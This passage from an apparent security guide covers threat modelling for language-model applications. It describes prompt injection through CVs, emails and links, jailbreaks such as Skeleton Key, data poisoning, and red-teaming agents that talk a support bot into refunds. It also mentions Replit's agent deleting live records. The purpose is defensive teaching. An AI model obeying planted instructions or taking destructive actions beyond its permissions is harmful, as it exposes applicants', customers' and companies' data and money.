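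Some products apply the same ideas under other names. In October 2025, OpenAI gave its Atlas browser a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials. This removes most of property B, and Willison called the mode very smart. Atlas also had a watch mode, meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. When Willison tested it on GitHub and a banking site, the agent kept working after he switched to another application.

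## Checklists and standards for finding what can go wrong

A team can apply these designs only to threats it has thought of, and it can easily overlook some if it starts from an open question like "What can go wrong?" A checklist helps the team remember them. The best-known checklist is more than twenty years older than the current generation of language models, but a team can still use it to find many of the problems in the hiring assistant.

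### STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999. The name comes from the initials of six types of threat, each of which violates a property a secure system should have.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example in the hiring assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Authenticity | The model puts another recruiter's name in a search, and the database accepts it |
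| Tampering | Integrity | A recruiter edits the saved conversation so that the model seems to have agreed to a forbidden request |
| Repudiation | Accountability | A recruiter denies having asked for an invitation, and the log can't settle the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The chat window loads an image from a web address that contains an applicant's salary |
| Denial of service | Availability | Somebody submits thousands of enormous CVs and uses up the month's budget for the model |
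| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A sentence hidden in a CV makes the assistant send an invitation, which applicants have no right to do |

The team goes through its data-flow diagram and considers which of the six STRIDE threats could happen to each element. A common shortcut is to consider all six for a process, but only spoofing and repudiation for an external entity. For data stores and data flows, the main threats are tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

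Repudiation is easy to skip, and language models make it harder to deal with. In ordinary software, a log entry showing that a recruiter sent an invitation is fairly good evidence that the recruiter pressed a button. In the hiring assistant, the same entry could result from the recruiter's request, a sentence in a CV or a mistake by the model. The company can investigate only if it stores the whole prompt with each tool call and records where each piece of text came from. That log will contain many CVs, so the company has to protect it too.

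STRIDE is less helpful when nobody is attacking. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger the wrong refund rule without any spoofing or tampering, and a model that scores women lower than men doesn't fit any of the six threat types either. STRIDE also treats the model as one more process, so a team using it may overlook how models differ from other software.

### PHANTOM-B

In July 2026 Shostack published PHANTOM-B, a counterpart to STRIDE for language models. It has eight threats, which the hiring company could turn into questions:

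- Prompt injection: could a recruiter's message or an applicant's CV redirect the model?
- Hallucination: what happens if the assistant credits someone with a degree they don't hold?
- Anthropomorphisation: does any safeguard assume that the model will behave like a conscientious employee?
- Non-explainability: could the company tell a rejected applicant the real reason?
- Training issues: could poor or planted training data affect the scores?
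- Over-reliance: do recruiters interview whoever comes top without reading the CVs?
- Missing security engineering: has the company done the ordinary work, such as checking permissions?
- Biases: does the model favour some groups of applicants?

PHANTOM-B covers only the model's part of the system. Shostack compares it to a fixed camera lens, which does one job better than a zoom lens. In his example, a product runs a downloaded model behind a front end. PHANTOM-B applies to the front end and the running model, while STRIDE applies to everything, including the download and the customer's computer.

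It is also meant for companies that use a model rather than train one. These companies can't change the training data, but they can consider it when choosing a model. Shostack cites Souly and colleagues, who found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of very different sizes respond to a trigger. An applicant is unlikely to go to that trouble for one job, so the hiring company can reasonably put this threat near the bottom of its own list.

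A team shouldn't use PHANTOM-B alone because its focus is narrow. The shared account that exposed Bristol's applicants to a Leeds recruiter is an ordinary permissions mistake, and only the catch-all "missing security engineering" would lead a team to it. Shostack's fuller list of questions includes one about which data the model can access, but none of the eight initials stands for that question. A team working from the initials might analyse hallucination well and never check the database account.

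Anthropomorphisation is an odd item because it is a mistake in the team's thinking rather than something that happens to the software, but it is useful for checking a finished threat model. If the response to a threat is "the system prompt forbids it", the team may be expecting the model to follow instructions as an employee would.

Over-reliance on language models can affect the threat model itself. During one of Shostack's courses, a student called a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good". The diagram had no trust boundaries, although the class had already discussed why they matter.

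Shostack intends the eight threats in PHANTOM-B as prompts for discussion, so a team needn't argue whether a false degree suggested by a planted sentence is an injection or a hallucination. PHANTOM-B deliberately leaves out defences, so a team has to find those elsewhere.

### The OWASP Top 10 for 2026

The new edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, published in August (OWASP, 2026), includes attack scenarios and recommended defences for each risk.

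| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The application exposes confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more power to act than its job requires |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A package, model or dataset from outside is compromised |
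| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone corrupts the data that shapes the model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests run up huge bills or exhaust the service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A believable wrong answer leads to a wrong decision or action |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Users extract instructions, tool descriptions or other text meant only for the model |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in document search let attackers plant results or infer other people's data |
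| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

The eighth entry used to cover only system prompts. According to SC Media, OWASP now advises developers to assume that users can discover any of this hidden text and never to rely on it alone to enforce permissions.

Even risks low on the list need attention. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a security company, explains that improper output handling now includes software that automatically fetches outside content named in a model's answer. EchoLeak sent data out of Copilot this way, so a team that considered only the first nine risks would miss the step that vendors usually fix first.

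Unbounded consumption rose partly because one request can now start a lot of work. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar told ReversingLabs, another security company, that a single request to an agent can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations. If the hiring company allowed each recruiter 100 requests a day and each request set off 200 model calls, one recruiter could cause 20,000 calls a day. A daily spending limit would work better than a limit on requests.

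The list covers models that are components of an application. For models that can call tools and keep memory between sessions, OWASP refers developers to a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, first published in December 2025. The hiring assistant can search a database and send email, so its developers need both lists.

OWASP generally advises developers to assume that someone will fool the model, and to build the rest of the system so that no serious harm results. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, worries that security teams will respond by adding more approval gates for agents. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it anew each time, so companies should concentrate on detecting failures and learning from them. This is a good argument for monitoring, but a database permission check can block access without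 predicting what the agent will do, and learning from a leak would not recover the records.

### How OWASP ranked the risks

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to process the records and that 6,639 had enough detail to sort.

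The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of practitioners.

These weights aren't enough to reproduce the list. Suppose OWASP had used them to average each risk's ranks in the vote and the incident data. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have come eleventh at best in the data, so it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure was the only risk on which the vote and the data fully agreed. If it came second in both, it would score 2 and take first place. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than plain ranks, such as scores that reflected the size of each lead.

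The incident data is also biased. Miessler complains in *OWASP Top 10 Lists Are Art Not Science* that vendors who submit data for OWASP lists favour the kinds of flaw that suit their business and training. Public databases avoid some of this bias, but they contain only what somebody noticed and chose to report.

### Is prompt injection overrated?

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams defend against prompt injection so heavily that few successful attacks reach a public database, and the count therefore understates the risk.

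Another possibility is that voters overrate prompt injection. Shostack observes that prompt injections became famous because they are easy to demonstrate and often funny, neither of which is a good measure of the damage they do. The opposite happened with misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom even though it was near the top in the incident data.

OWASP's explanation could account for almost any low number of incidents, so it needs evidence from outside the incident data. If it is right, attackers should be making many serious attempts, and defences should be stopping most of them. The web searches by Khodayari and colleagues and by Google found mostly crude attempts, so there is little sign of the serious ones. Defences probably do stop many of the crude attempts. But Nasr and colleagues got past most of the published defences they tested, so it is hard to believe that defences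 are also stopping skilled attackers. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them, which is some evidence against the idea that defences have kept the numbers down.

So the count is probably low largely because few capable attackers bother with prompt injection. The group that compromised LiteLLM stole many credentials without manipulating a model. This somewhat supports the view that voters overrate the risk, at least judging by what has happened so far.

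The databases may also record prompt injections under other names. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes how OWASP arranges its ten risks in three rings: ways in, weaknesses that amplify an attack, and final harms. Prompt injection is a way in, while information disclosure and misinformation are final harms. EchoLeak passed through all three rings, so a classifier working from its official records could reasonably have sorted it under information disclosure or improper output handling instead of prompt injection. Prompt injection would be undercounted most if each record counted towards only one risk.

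Victims may never notice a leak like EchoLeak, whereas they can see a wrong answer. Vulnerability databases also mostly list flaws in widely used products, so an attack in which an applicant fools one company's private hiring assistant will probably never appear in them.

Even an accurate count would not measure risk, because incidents differ in severity. Air Canada's wrong answer cost it less than a thousand dollars, while a successful attack like EchoLeak could cost a company far more. Ranking prompt injection first is therefore defensible as a judgement about the harm it could do. But the incident data doesn't support that judgement, and the defence effect is at most part of the reason. Companies' own logs of blocked and successful attacks would be better evidence than another vote, especially if they covered similar applications with and without defences.

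A team reviewing one application doesn't need to wait for the answer. The hiring assistant reads text from strangers and can send email, so prompt injection belongs near the top of its threat model regardless of the national or global count. Misinformation probably deserves more of the team's time if the application is a chatbot that has no tools and reads only its customers' own messages. Neither the vote nor the incident count measures how bad an attack would be in a particular product. Microsoft has a separate severity table for that.

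### What MITRE ATLAS adds

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. It groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as getting in or getting data out, and includes case studies. The format comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems, and Shostack notes that the two share most of their stages.

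Shostack rates ATLAS high for detail, effort to learn and effort to use, and rates PHANTOM-B low on all three. He is comparing his own product, PHANTOM-B, with its rivals, but the difference is plausible because PHANTOM-B is a list of eight items and ATLAS is a large catalogue.

For a first review, the hiring company could use STRIDE on the whole diagram and PHANTOM-B on the model, then go through the OWASP list to catch omissions and find defences. ATLAS is worth the effort when the company plans a red-team exercise, because testers need a complete route from a CV to the stolen records. An appendix to the new OWASP list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, so a team can look up the ATLAS techniques that match a risk it has already found.

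### ETSI's baseline requirements

Official standards are less useful for thinking up threats, but a team can use them to work out when to do the work and whom to inform. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published baseline security requirements for AI as a technical specification in 2025 and has since turned them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. It sets out 13 principles that cover a system's life from design to disposal.

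One principle requires both the developer and the organisation that operates the system to analyse threats, and to deal with any new risk when someone adds or changes a setting. A team that reviews its threat model only when it changes the code would miss a change such as turning off a model's reasoning mode, which mattered a good deal in Cisco's tests of Grok.

Developers must also manage the risk from functions that the application doesn't need. If the hiring assistant uses only text but its model also accepts images, the company could turn off image input to remove one place where an attacker could hide instructions.

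Developers who can't resolve a threat must tell the operator, which needs the information for its own threat model and must pass it on to users. The hiring company is both developer and operator, so it would have to warn its recruiters directly that a CV may still mislead the assistant. The standard doesn't prescribe a method, and following it is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

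### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many organisations use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. It could, for example, spell out what least privilege, one of the controls, means for an agent's tools.

On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed its project for AI overlays *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order of 29 September required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The overlays still cover the same assistants and agents, not machines cleverer than people. Older documents keep the old name, so a developer looking for them may need to search under both names.

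By then NIST had published a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline of one overlay, in January 2026. The outline was a discussion draft on predictive AI, which uses past data to forecast outcomes or classify things. NIST also planned overlays for generative assistants, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. None of the five overlays was finished.

These categories may be awkward to apply to a system like the hiring assistant. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists reviewing CVs for hiring as an example of predictive AI, but the assistant also runs on a generative model and calls tools, so it could fall under three overlays. Until the overlays are ready, a company that already uses SP 800-53 can apply the existing controls to the application's accounts, logs and permissions, which work much as they do in other software.

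### What EU law requires

Two EU laws may require parts of this work. The hiring company has its offices in Britain, but the laws could still apply to it if it sold the assistant to employers in the EU.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, including software, that a manufacturer puts on the EU market. Constantin (2026) sets out its dates in The Next Web's *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*:

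| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Act, including a documented assessment of the product's security risks |

Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the limit would be €15 million, because 2.5 per cent of its turnover is only €2.5 million.

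The Act covers products, not how customers deploy them. If the hiring company built the assistant only for its own recruiters, it would not be putting a product on the market. If it sold the assistant to other employers as software to install, it would be a manufacturer, and the required risk assessment would include much of what a threat model covers. It would also need someone who could recognise an attack and report it within a day, including at weekends. A service that customers use only through a web browser generally falls outside the Act.

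Article 15 of the AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, including those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, such as an assistant that scores CVs. The provider must make such a system resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes.

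An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV fits that description well. A recruiter who jailbreaks the assistant fits it less clearly, because the recruiter is an authorised user. A company that worked only from the wording of Article 15 might therefore overlook the recruiter.

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for hiring systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Many guides to the Act were written before the proposal, so a provider should take the date from the consolidated text in force. If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that Act's essential requirements, EU law treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

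## Comparing the cases: how severe is a jailbreak?

After working through the checklists, a team must decide which threats to deal with first. The type of attack is a poor guide to severity. A customer got DPD's chatbot to ignore its instructions and write a rude poem. EchoLeak used an email to do much the same thing to Copilot, but it could have let an attacker take a company's confidential files.

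### Four applications side by side

| | Customer chatbot | Decision system | Document assistant | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | Chevrolet of Watsonville, Air Canada | CV screening, expense approval | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Cursor, Codex, Replit |
| Who attacks | A customer, or nobody | The person the model is judging | An outsider who sends an email | Someone whose text the agent reads, or nobody |
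| Whose access the attack uses | The company's, to speak in its name | The company's, to approve or invite | The employee's | The engineer's, with any saved keys |
| What the model can reach | The customer's screen | The score or approval that triggers the next step | The employee's mail and files, and a way out | Any program on the machine, and sometimes live systems |
| Who is harmed | The company, or a customer who believes a wrong answer | The company and honest applicants | The employee and the company | The company and everyone whose data it holds |
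| Which control decides the outcome | Fixed wording for anything that commits the company | Limits in code on what the model may approve | Keeping outside text away from private files, or closing the way out | An account that can't do serious damage |

In each application, the harm comes when a person or program outside the model acts on the model's text. A customer believes an offer, a program compares a score with a threshold, an email client loads an image, or a shell runs a command. The controls in the last row work at that point or earlier, and none depends on the model refusing.

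All four can also go wrong without an attacker, as Air Canada's chatbot and Replit's assistant did.

The applications differ most in how much more the model is allowed to do than the attacker. Suppose Skeleton Key works on all four, and each has sensible permissions. The chatbot's visitor gets an embarrassing screenshot. The Copilot user gets files they could already open, and the engineer using the coding agent runs commands they could have typed themselves. In the decision system, the employee gets money for a false expense claim. When users jailbreak the model themselves, the decision system is therefore the most worrying of the four, although it may have no tools and looks much less dangerous than a coding agent.

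Indirect prompt injection changes the order of severity. The document assistant and the coding agent become the worst cases, because an outsider has none of the employee's or the engineer's access. A job candidate can still get an undeserved interview by hiding a sentence in a CV. An outsider can't inject instructions into a chatbot that reads only its customers' messages.

### Why a jailbreak has no severity of its own

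In its post of 4 June 2024, Microsoft treats a jailbreak as a technique that should have no incident severity of its own. Severity comes from the consequence: which guardrail failed, who could see the result, and whether the system acted on it. The same principle works for indirect prompt injection.

The hiring company should therefore file a separate ticket for each thing a newly published jailbreak could cause, such as speculation about an applicant's health or a search of another office's records, and rate each one separately instead of marking the whole jailbreak "high". These ratings can change even if the model stays the same. Once the database enforces the rule against searching other offices' records, the ticket about records becomes trivial. Adding an email function can make an old jailbreak serious.

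Similarly, if an attacker can combine a flaw in Windows with something Windows does by design to get a worse result, Microsoft rates the flaw by that result. An assistant that can send email does so by design, so a jailbreak that makes it send applicants' files to a stranger should get the rating for leaked files.

*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, scored several ways of jailbreaking a model and rated most of them equally severe. It did so because it assumed that any successful jailbreak gives the attacker complete control of the model and access to some sensitive data. That assumption may suit an assistant on a shared account, but it is far too pessimistic for a chatbot that has access only to a shop's opening hours.

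### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft publishes the table that its security response team uses as a guide when it rates reported flaws in its AI products. For prompt injection, the table has three rows:

| What the attacker can do | Severity |
| --- | --- |
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything | Critical |
| The same, but the user has to click or do something else first | Important |
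| Influence or manipulate the output | No grade |

Both graded rows require harm to another user. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), which introduced the scheme, excluded manipulated answers shown only to the attacker. Microsoft's bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting flaws, have a similar exclusion. In a contest for Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026, the company offered up to $8,000 for a critical flaw in the category that includes prompt injection, up to $4,000 for an important one, and nothing for lower grades.

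The ungraded row covers some real attacks. Microsoft (2026) found websites with links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt plants instructions in the assistant's memory, where they can bias later answers, such as recommendations. The attack doesn't require any data to leave the assistant.

In 2023 Microsoft listed extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, with a severity that depended on how confidential the prompt was. In its current table, Microsoft does not count extraction as a vulnerability. It gives no reason, but the change fits OWASP's advice to assume that users can discover the prompt. On that assumption, putting a database password in the prompt is itself the mistake, whether or not anyone extracts it.

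A leak can still cost a company money, as with the car dealer's lowest price, so it belongs in the company's own threat model. Microsoft still rates a leak as important if it lets an attacker extract another user's confidential input.

**Harmful content.** Microsoft has a separate list of 11 categories for harmful content, such as hate speech and weapons instructions. For these reports, Microsoft decides only whether they are in scope for investigation and does not grade their severity. It considers how detailed the response is, whether the information is available elsewhere, and how the user was interacting with the model.

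It makes sense to keep content separate, because the security grades depend on whose data or privileges the attacker gained, and a recipe for explosives involves neither. Its harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. But it is a little strange that everything Microsoft requested in its 2024 test of Skeleton Key would fall under content, so the test's results would have no severity grade. Fairness is also on the content list, so a hiring assistant that marks women down would get no grade, although the company could be sued for it.

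A harm can be serious even if it has no severity grade. A developer whose chatbot talks to people in distress should put harmful advice about self-harm at the top of its own list of threats, however Microsoft handles such reports.

### Rating the cases

Microsoft wrote the table for its own products, but other developers can apply it to theirs. A flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio that let an attacker run code on a programmer's computer is a useful comparison for Cursor.

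| Case | Rating by the table | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot offers a car for one dollar | No grade | The attacker changed only the output |
| Hidden text raises a CV's score | No grade if a recruiter decides, arguably critical if the score sends the invitation | An automatic invitation is an action in the recruiter's name |
| A false story gets an expense claim paid | No row fits | The victim is the company, not another user |
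| EchoLeak | Critical | It took another user's data without a click |
| Cursor's allowlist | Critical | It let an attacker run commands as the user without approval |
| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio | Important | The user had to trigger the attack |

The expense claim shows a gap in the table. Microsoft has to protect its many customers from one another, so it looks for harm to another user. A company that lets a model approve payments also has to protect itself from the user. It could add a row for attacks that make the company do something the attacker isn't entitled to, and grade those attacks by the largest sum the model can approve.

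The CV would probably have been rated more severe under the 2023 explanation, which set a higher severity when a manipulated response affected decisions about other users. The current table has no such wording. The hiring company would do better to keep the older rule, because an applicant who cheats their way onto a shortlist pushes someone else off it.

The wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot and the database deletion by Replit's agent don't get a security rating either, because neither involved an attacker. A team that set its priorities from this table alone would leave both out.

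The official ratings agree with the table in two cases. Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, and GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2025-53773* (2025) records that Microsoft rated the Visual Studio flaw important. Microsoft and NIST scored EchoLeak differently under CVSS, the usual system for scoring software flaws from 0 to 10. GCVE lists 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST.

CVSS scores the ease of an attack and its impact separately. NIST and Microsoft both gave EchoLeak 3.9 for ease. NIST gave it 3.6 for impact, so its total was 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. Microsoft thought the attacker could also alter some data and affect more than the flawed component, so it scored the impact at 4.7. CVSS adds 8 per cent for that wider reach, which brought Microsoft's total to 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3.

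The disagreement over Cursor's flaw was about how easy it was to exploit. GCVE (2026) shows a score of 7.2 from GitHub, which issued the record, and 9.8 from NIST. Both rated the impact high in every respect, but GitHub thought the attack was difficult and NIST did not. They also used different versions of CVSS, which may account for part of the gap. Since experts can differ this much on a published flaw, a team shouldn't spend long debating the exact score of a hypothetical threat.

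### What a click is worth

The rule about clicks is older than language models. For ordinary server software, Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* also allows severity to be lowered from critical to important when an attack needs user interaction. Such attacks fail more often because the victim may ignore the link or become suspicious.

Requiring a click gives less protection when the attacker can approach more people. Suppose each employee has a 5 per cent chance of clicking, independently of the others. If the attacker writes to 50 employees who can all open the same shared files, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. A company with shared files should therefore treat a one-click attack on them almost as seriously as a zero-click attack. Lowering the severity rating because the attack needs a click makes more sense for a private mailbox that only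 one person can open.

It isn't always obvious what counts as user interaction. EchoLeak worked only after an employee asked Copilot a question, but Microsoft recorded no user interaction, presumably because asking questions is the normal way to use Copilot. The newer version of CVSS has a middle category, passive interaction, which the Codex record in GCVE (2025) uses.

Microsoft doesn't always follow its own table. In June 2026, researchers at Varonis published SearchLeak, an attack that could take emails and files from Copilot after a single click. According to the table, it should have been rated important, but Microsoft rated it critical, with a CVSS score of only 6.5. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) reports that three months earlier, another Copilot leak that needed user interaction was rated important by Microsoft, with a higher score of 7.1.

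Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, which may explain the difference. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) points out that SearchLeak's link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so phishing filters were unlikely to stop it. Few victims would have had reason to hesitate before clicking it.

### Does likelihood belong in the ranking?

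Traditional risk management scores each threat by multiplying its impact by its likelihood, then deals with the highest scores first. For products used on a massive scale, Microsoft would prioritize threats by impact alone, because multiplying a high impact by a tiny likelihood creates "false comfort" and can lead a team to dismiss a severe risk. Microsoft would use likelihood only to choose the kind of response.

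Its example is a failure that happens once in a million interactions. Suppose each such failure shows one customer's records to another and takes three hours to investigate.

| Interactions a day | Failures | Investigation time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | One every 10 days | 3 hours every 10 days |
| 20 million | 20 a day | 60 hours a day |
| 2 billion | 2,000 a day | 6,000 hours a day |

Every row has the same impact per leak and the same likelihood per interaction. At 100,000 interactions a day, one employee can investigate each leak by hand. At 20 million, the work would occupy about eight people every day, and at 2 billion the company would need software to detect and contain the leaks. This supports Microsoft's advice to rely on people for rare severe failures and on automated controls for frequent ones.

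It does less to support the advice on priorities. Say each leak costs £20,000, and the same product also gives the wrong opening hours in one conversation out of 20, at a cost of £1 each time. The expected cost per conversation is 2p for the leaks and 5p for the opening hours, so ranking by expected cost puts the opening hours first. At 20 million conversations a day, the costs are £400,000 and £1 million, and the order is the same because volume multiplies both figures equally. The false comfort comes from stopping at "one in a million" without multiplying by the volume, since a team that worked out the daily total would hardly be reassured by 20 leaks a day.

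A better reason to be wary of multiplication is that the likelihood is usually a guess. If the leak happens once in 100,000 conversations, its expected cost rises to 20p and it moves to the top of the list. An error of that size is quite possible, given that Franco's judges disagreed by a factor of three about the same replies. An attacker can also make a rare failure common by looking for the input that causes it.

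Measuring harm in money also obscures differences between kinds of harm. Twenty million people who turn up at a closed shop are annoyed for an afternoon, while someone whose medical history has leaked can't make it private again. For irreversible harms like this, Microsoft recommends deciding early what the system should never do. If a team can't secure a feature against unacceptable harm, it should rethink the feature.

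### When several threats are equally bad

Ranking threats by impact alone leaves many ties. An assistant with access to a valuable database may face a dozen threats that all end with the loss of that database. A small team can't deal with all of them in the same week, and rating every one critical doesn't help it choose which to handle first.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) studies this problem in a medical assistant. One goal of an attacker might be to alter the assistant's treatment advice, and the paper lists five routes to it, including prompt injection, poor session handling, and tampering with the model. Every route leads to the same harm, so the paper scores them by how easy each would be to exploit. The scores are rough because they use published flaws in other products as stand-ins. They can still help a team close the easiest routes first, which matters because an attacker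 needs only one.

Microsoft's severity table also takes likelihood into account. A victim whose mailbox leaks after a click loses as much as one whose mailbox leaks without a click, and the zero-click attack gets the higher grade mainly because it is more likely to succeed. A zero-click attack also has a greater total impact because it reaches more victims, but that number depends on how likely each attempt is to work.

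Ready-made estimates of likelihood aren't much use here. EPSS, a public scoring system, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. According to GCVE, it still gave EchoLeak about 7 per cent in November 2026, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers 18 months earlier. EPSS also has no figures for one company's private hiring assistant.

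A team can instead sort its threats into a few broad bands by impact, and then order each band with simple questions. The hiring company might have these three threats in its top band:

| Threat | Who or what could cause it | Time needed for a fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A CV makes the assistant email applicants' files to a stranger | Anyone who applies for a job | A day, to limit whom the assistant can email and what it can send |
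| A malicious package copies the database key | A group that can compromise a popular package | Half a day, for a lock file and a waiting period |
| The coding agent deletes live records | An ordinary mistake | An hour, to take the key off the engineers' machines |

The company can decide what to fix first without making up probabilities. It should start with the engineers' key, because removing it takes an hour and also limits what a malicious package could steal. The CV comes next, since any applicant can try that attack for free. The package can wait until the following day.

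The team should use likelihood only to order threats within a band. If they also used it to move a threat into a lower band, the false comfort would return, and they might never spend the half day on the package. Microsoft asks for an explicit response plan for every threat, however unlikely. The plan for a very unlikely threat can be short, perhaps naming who would shut the assistant down and how to reach them at the weekend.

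## A worked security review: a support assistant that can issue refunds

Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen equipment has built a support assistant on another company's hosted model. The assistant answers customers in a chat window, reads the emails they send and looks up their orders. One customer in twenty has had access to it for a month. The shop plans to let it issue refunds as well, starting on Thursday.

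On Tuesday morning a researcher publishes a jailbreak that works on the same model. Like Skeleton Key, it takes a few messages and no technical skill. The team has a threat model from before the trial and two days to decide whether refunds can go ahead. (The shop, the jailbreak and all the figures about them are fictional.)

### The diagram

Microsoft advises teams to model the system as it really operates, because design documents simplify it. So the team follows one request through the live software:

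1. A customer logs in and writes a message, or sends an email to the support address. The application files each email under the account that matches the sender's address.
2. The application builds a prompt from the system prompt, the conversation and the customer's recent emails, and sends it to the model's host.
3. The model can call two tools. The lookup tool takes an order number and returns the order. The refund tool, which is still switched off, takes an order number, an amount and a destination. The destination can be the customer's card or a gift card sent to any email address.
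4. The refund tool pays from a service account at the shop's payment provider, which allows up to £20,000 a day.
5. The reply appears in the customer's browser and in a dashboard where support staff follow conversations.

The old diagram left out the dashboard, which a developer added during the trial. It also showed the emails as coming from customers, but anyone can forge a sender's address, so a stranger can put text in a customer's file. The team draws a trust boundary between the mailbox and the prompt.

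### Assets and forbidden actions

The shop wants to protect its money, its customers' addresses and order histories, and its reputation for correct answers. The new diagram shows that it also needs to protect staff accounts, because anyone who takes over a staff member's dashboard can read every conversation.

The team then lists what the assistant must never do, whatever anyone writes to it:

- refund more than the customer paid
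- send a refund anywhere except the card that paid for the order
- refund the same item twice
- show one customer another customer's order

Ordinary code can check each of these. The team leaves out "never approve an undeserved refund", because that depends on whether the customer's story is true.

The draft refund tool already breaks the rule about cards. A scenario in *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, shows how a customer might exploit this. A simulated customer returns a speaker and asks for the refund to be emailed to a different address as a new gift card. If the agent hesitates, the customer suggests that the agent's records are out of date, or asks it to add a small goodwill credit first.

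### The attackers

Most attackers will be customers with a login and a real order. Some will try a jailbreak they have read about, but the ones who know the refund policy may be more dangerous. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) built attacking agents that study the rules a customer-service agent must follow. The attacking agents' arguments worked better than standard jailbreak prompts and emotional manipulation, and simple defences gave only partial protection.

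An outsider without a login can send emails. Any visitor can read the code that the chat page sends to the browser. The team also accounts for accidents.

### The threat table

With the help of the usual checklists, the team had listed 11 threats before the trial.

| Threat | Who causes it | Response on file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A customer gets a refund that the rules exclude | A customer | The system prompt contains the rules |
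| A planted email makes the assistant send a gift card to a stranger | An outsider | The system prompt says to ignore instructions in emails |
| The assistant writes something offensive or dangerous | A customer | The model refuses |
| A customer enters someone else's order number and sees the order | A customer | Unfinished ticket |
| Someone copies the payment provider's key from the chat page | Any visitor | Unfinished ticket |
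| A script in a reply runs in a staff member's browser | A customer | Unfinished ticket |
| A flaw in an old package lets an attacker run code | An outsider | Unfinished ticket |
| Automated messages run up a huge bill | A customer | Unfinished ticket |
| The refund tool responds slowly, so the model tries again and pays twice | Nobody | Unfinished ticket |
| The assistant gives wrong advice about refunds | Nobody | The application shows the policy in fixed wording |
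| A customer extracts the system prompt | A customer | The prompt contains nothing secret |

None of the six threats with unfinished tickets requires a jailbreak. Microsoft has warned businesses that many AI risks come from familiar weaknesses such as excessive permissions and outdated software, according to Petri's *Microsoft Introduces AI Containment Strategies for Secure Enterprise Adoption*.

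The shop's order numbers run in sequence and the lookup tool doesn't check who owns an order, so a customer who mistypes one digit may see a stranger's address. A developer left the payment key in the chat page's code after a test. Anyone who finds it can issue refunds without using the assistant.

The dashboard problem comes from unsafe handling of output. The dashboard treats each reply as part of a web page, so a customer can ask the assistant to repeat text that contains a script. The script then runs with the access of whichever staff member opens the conversation.

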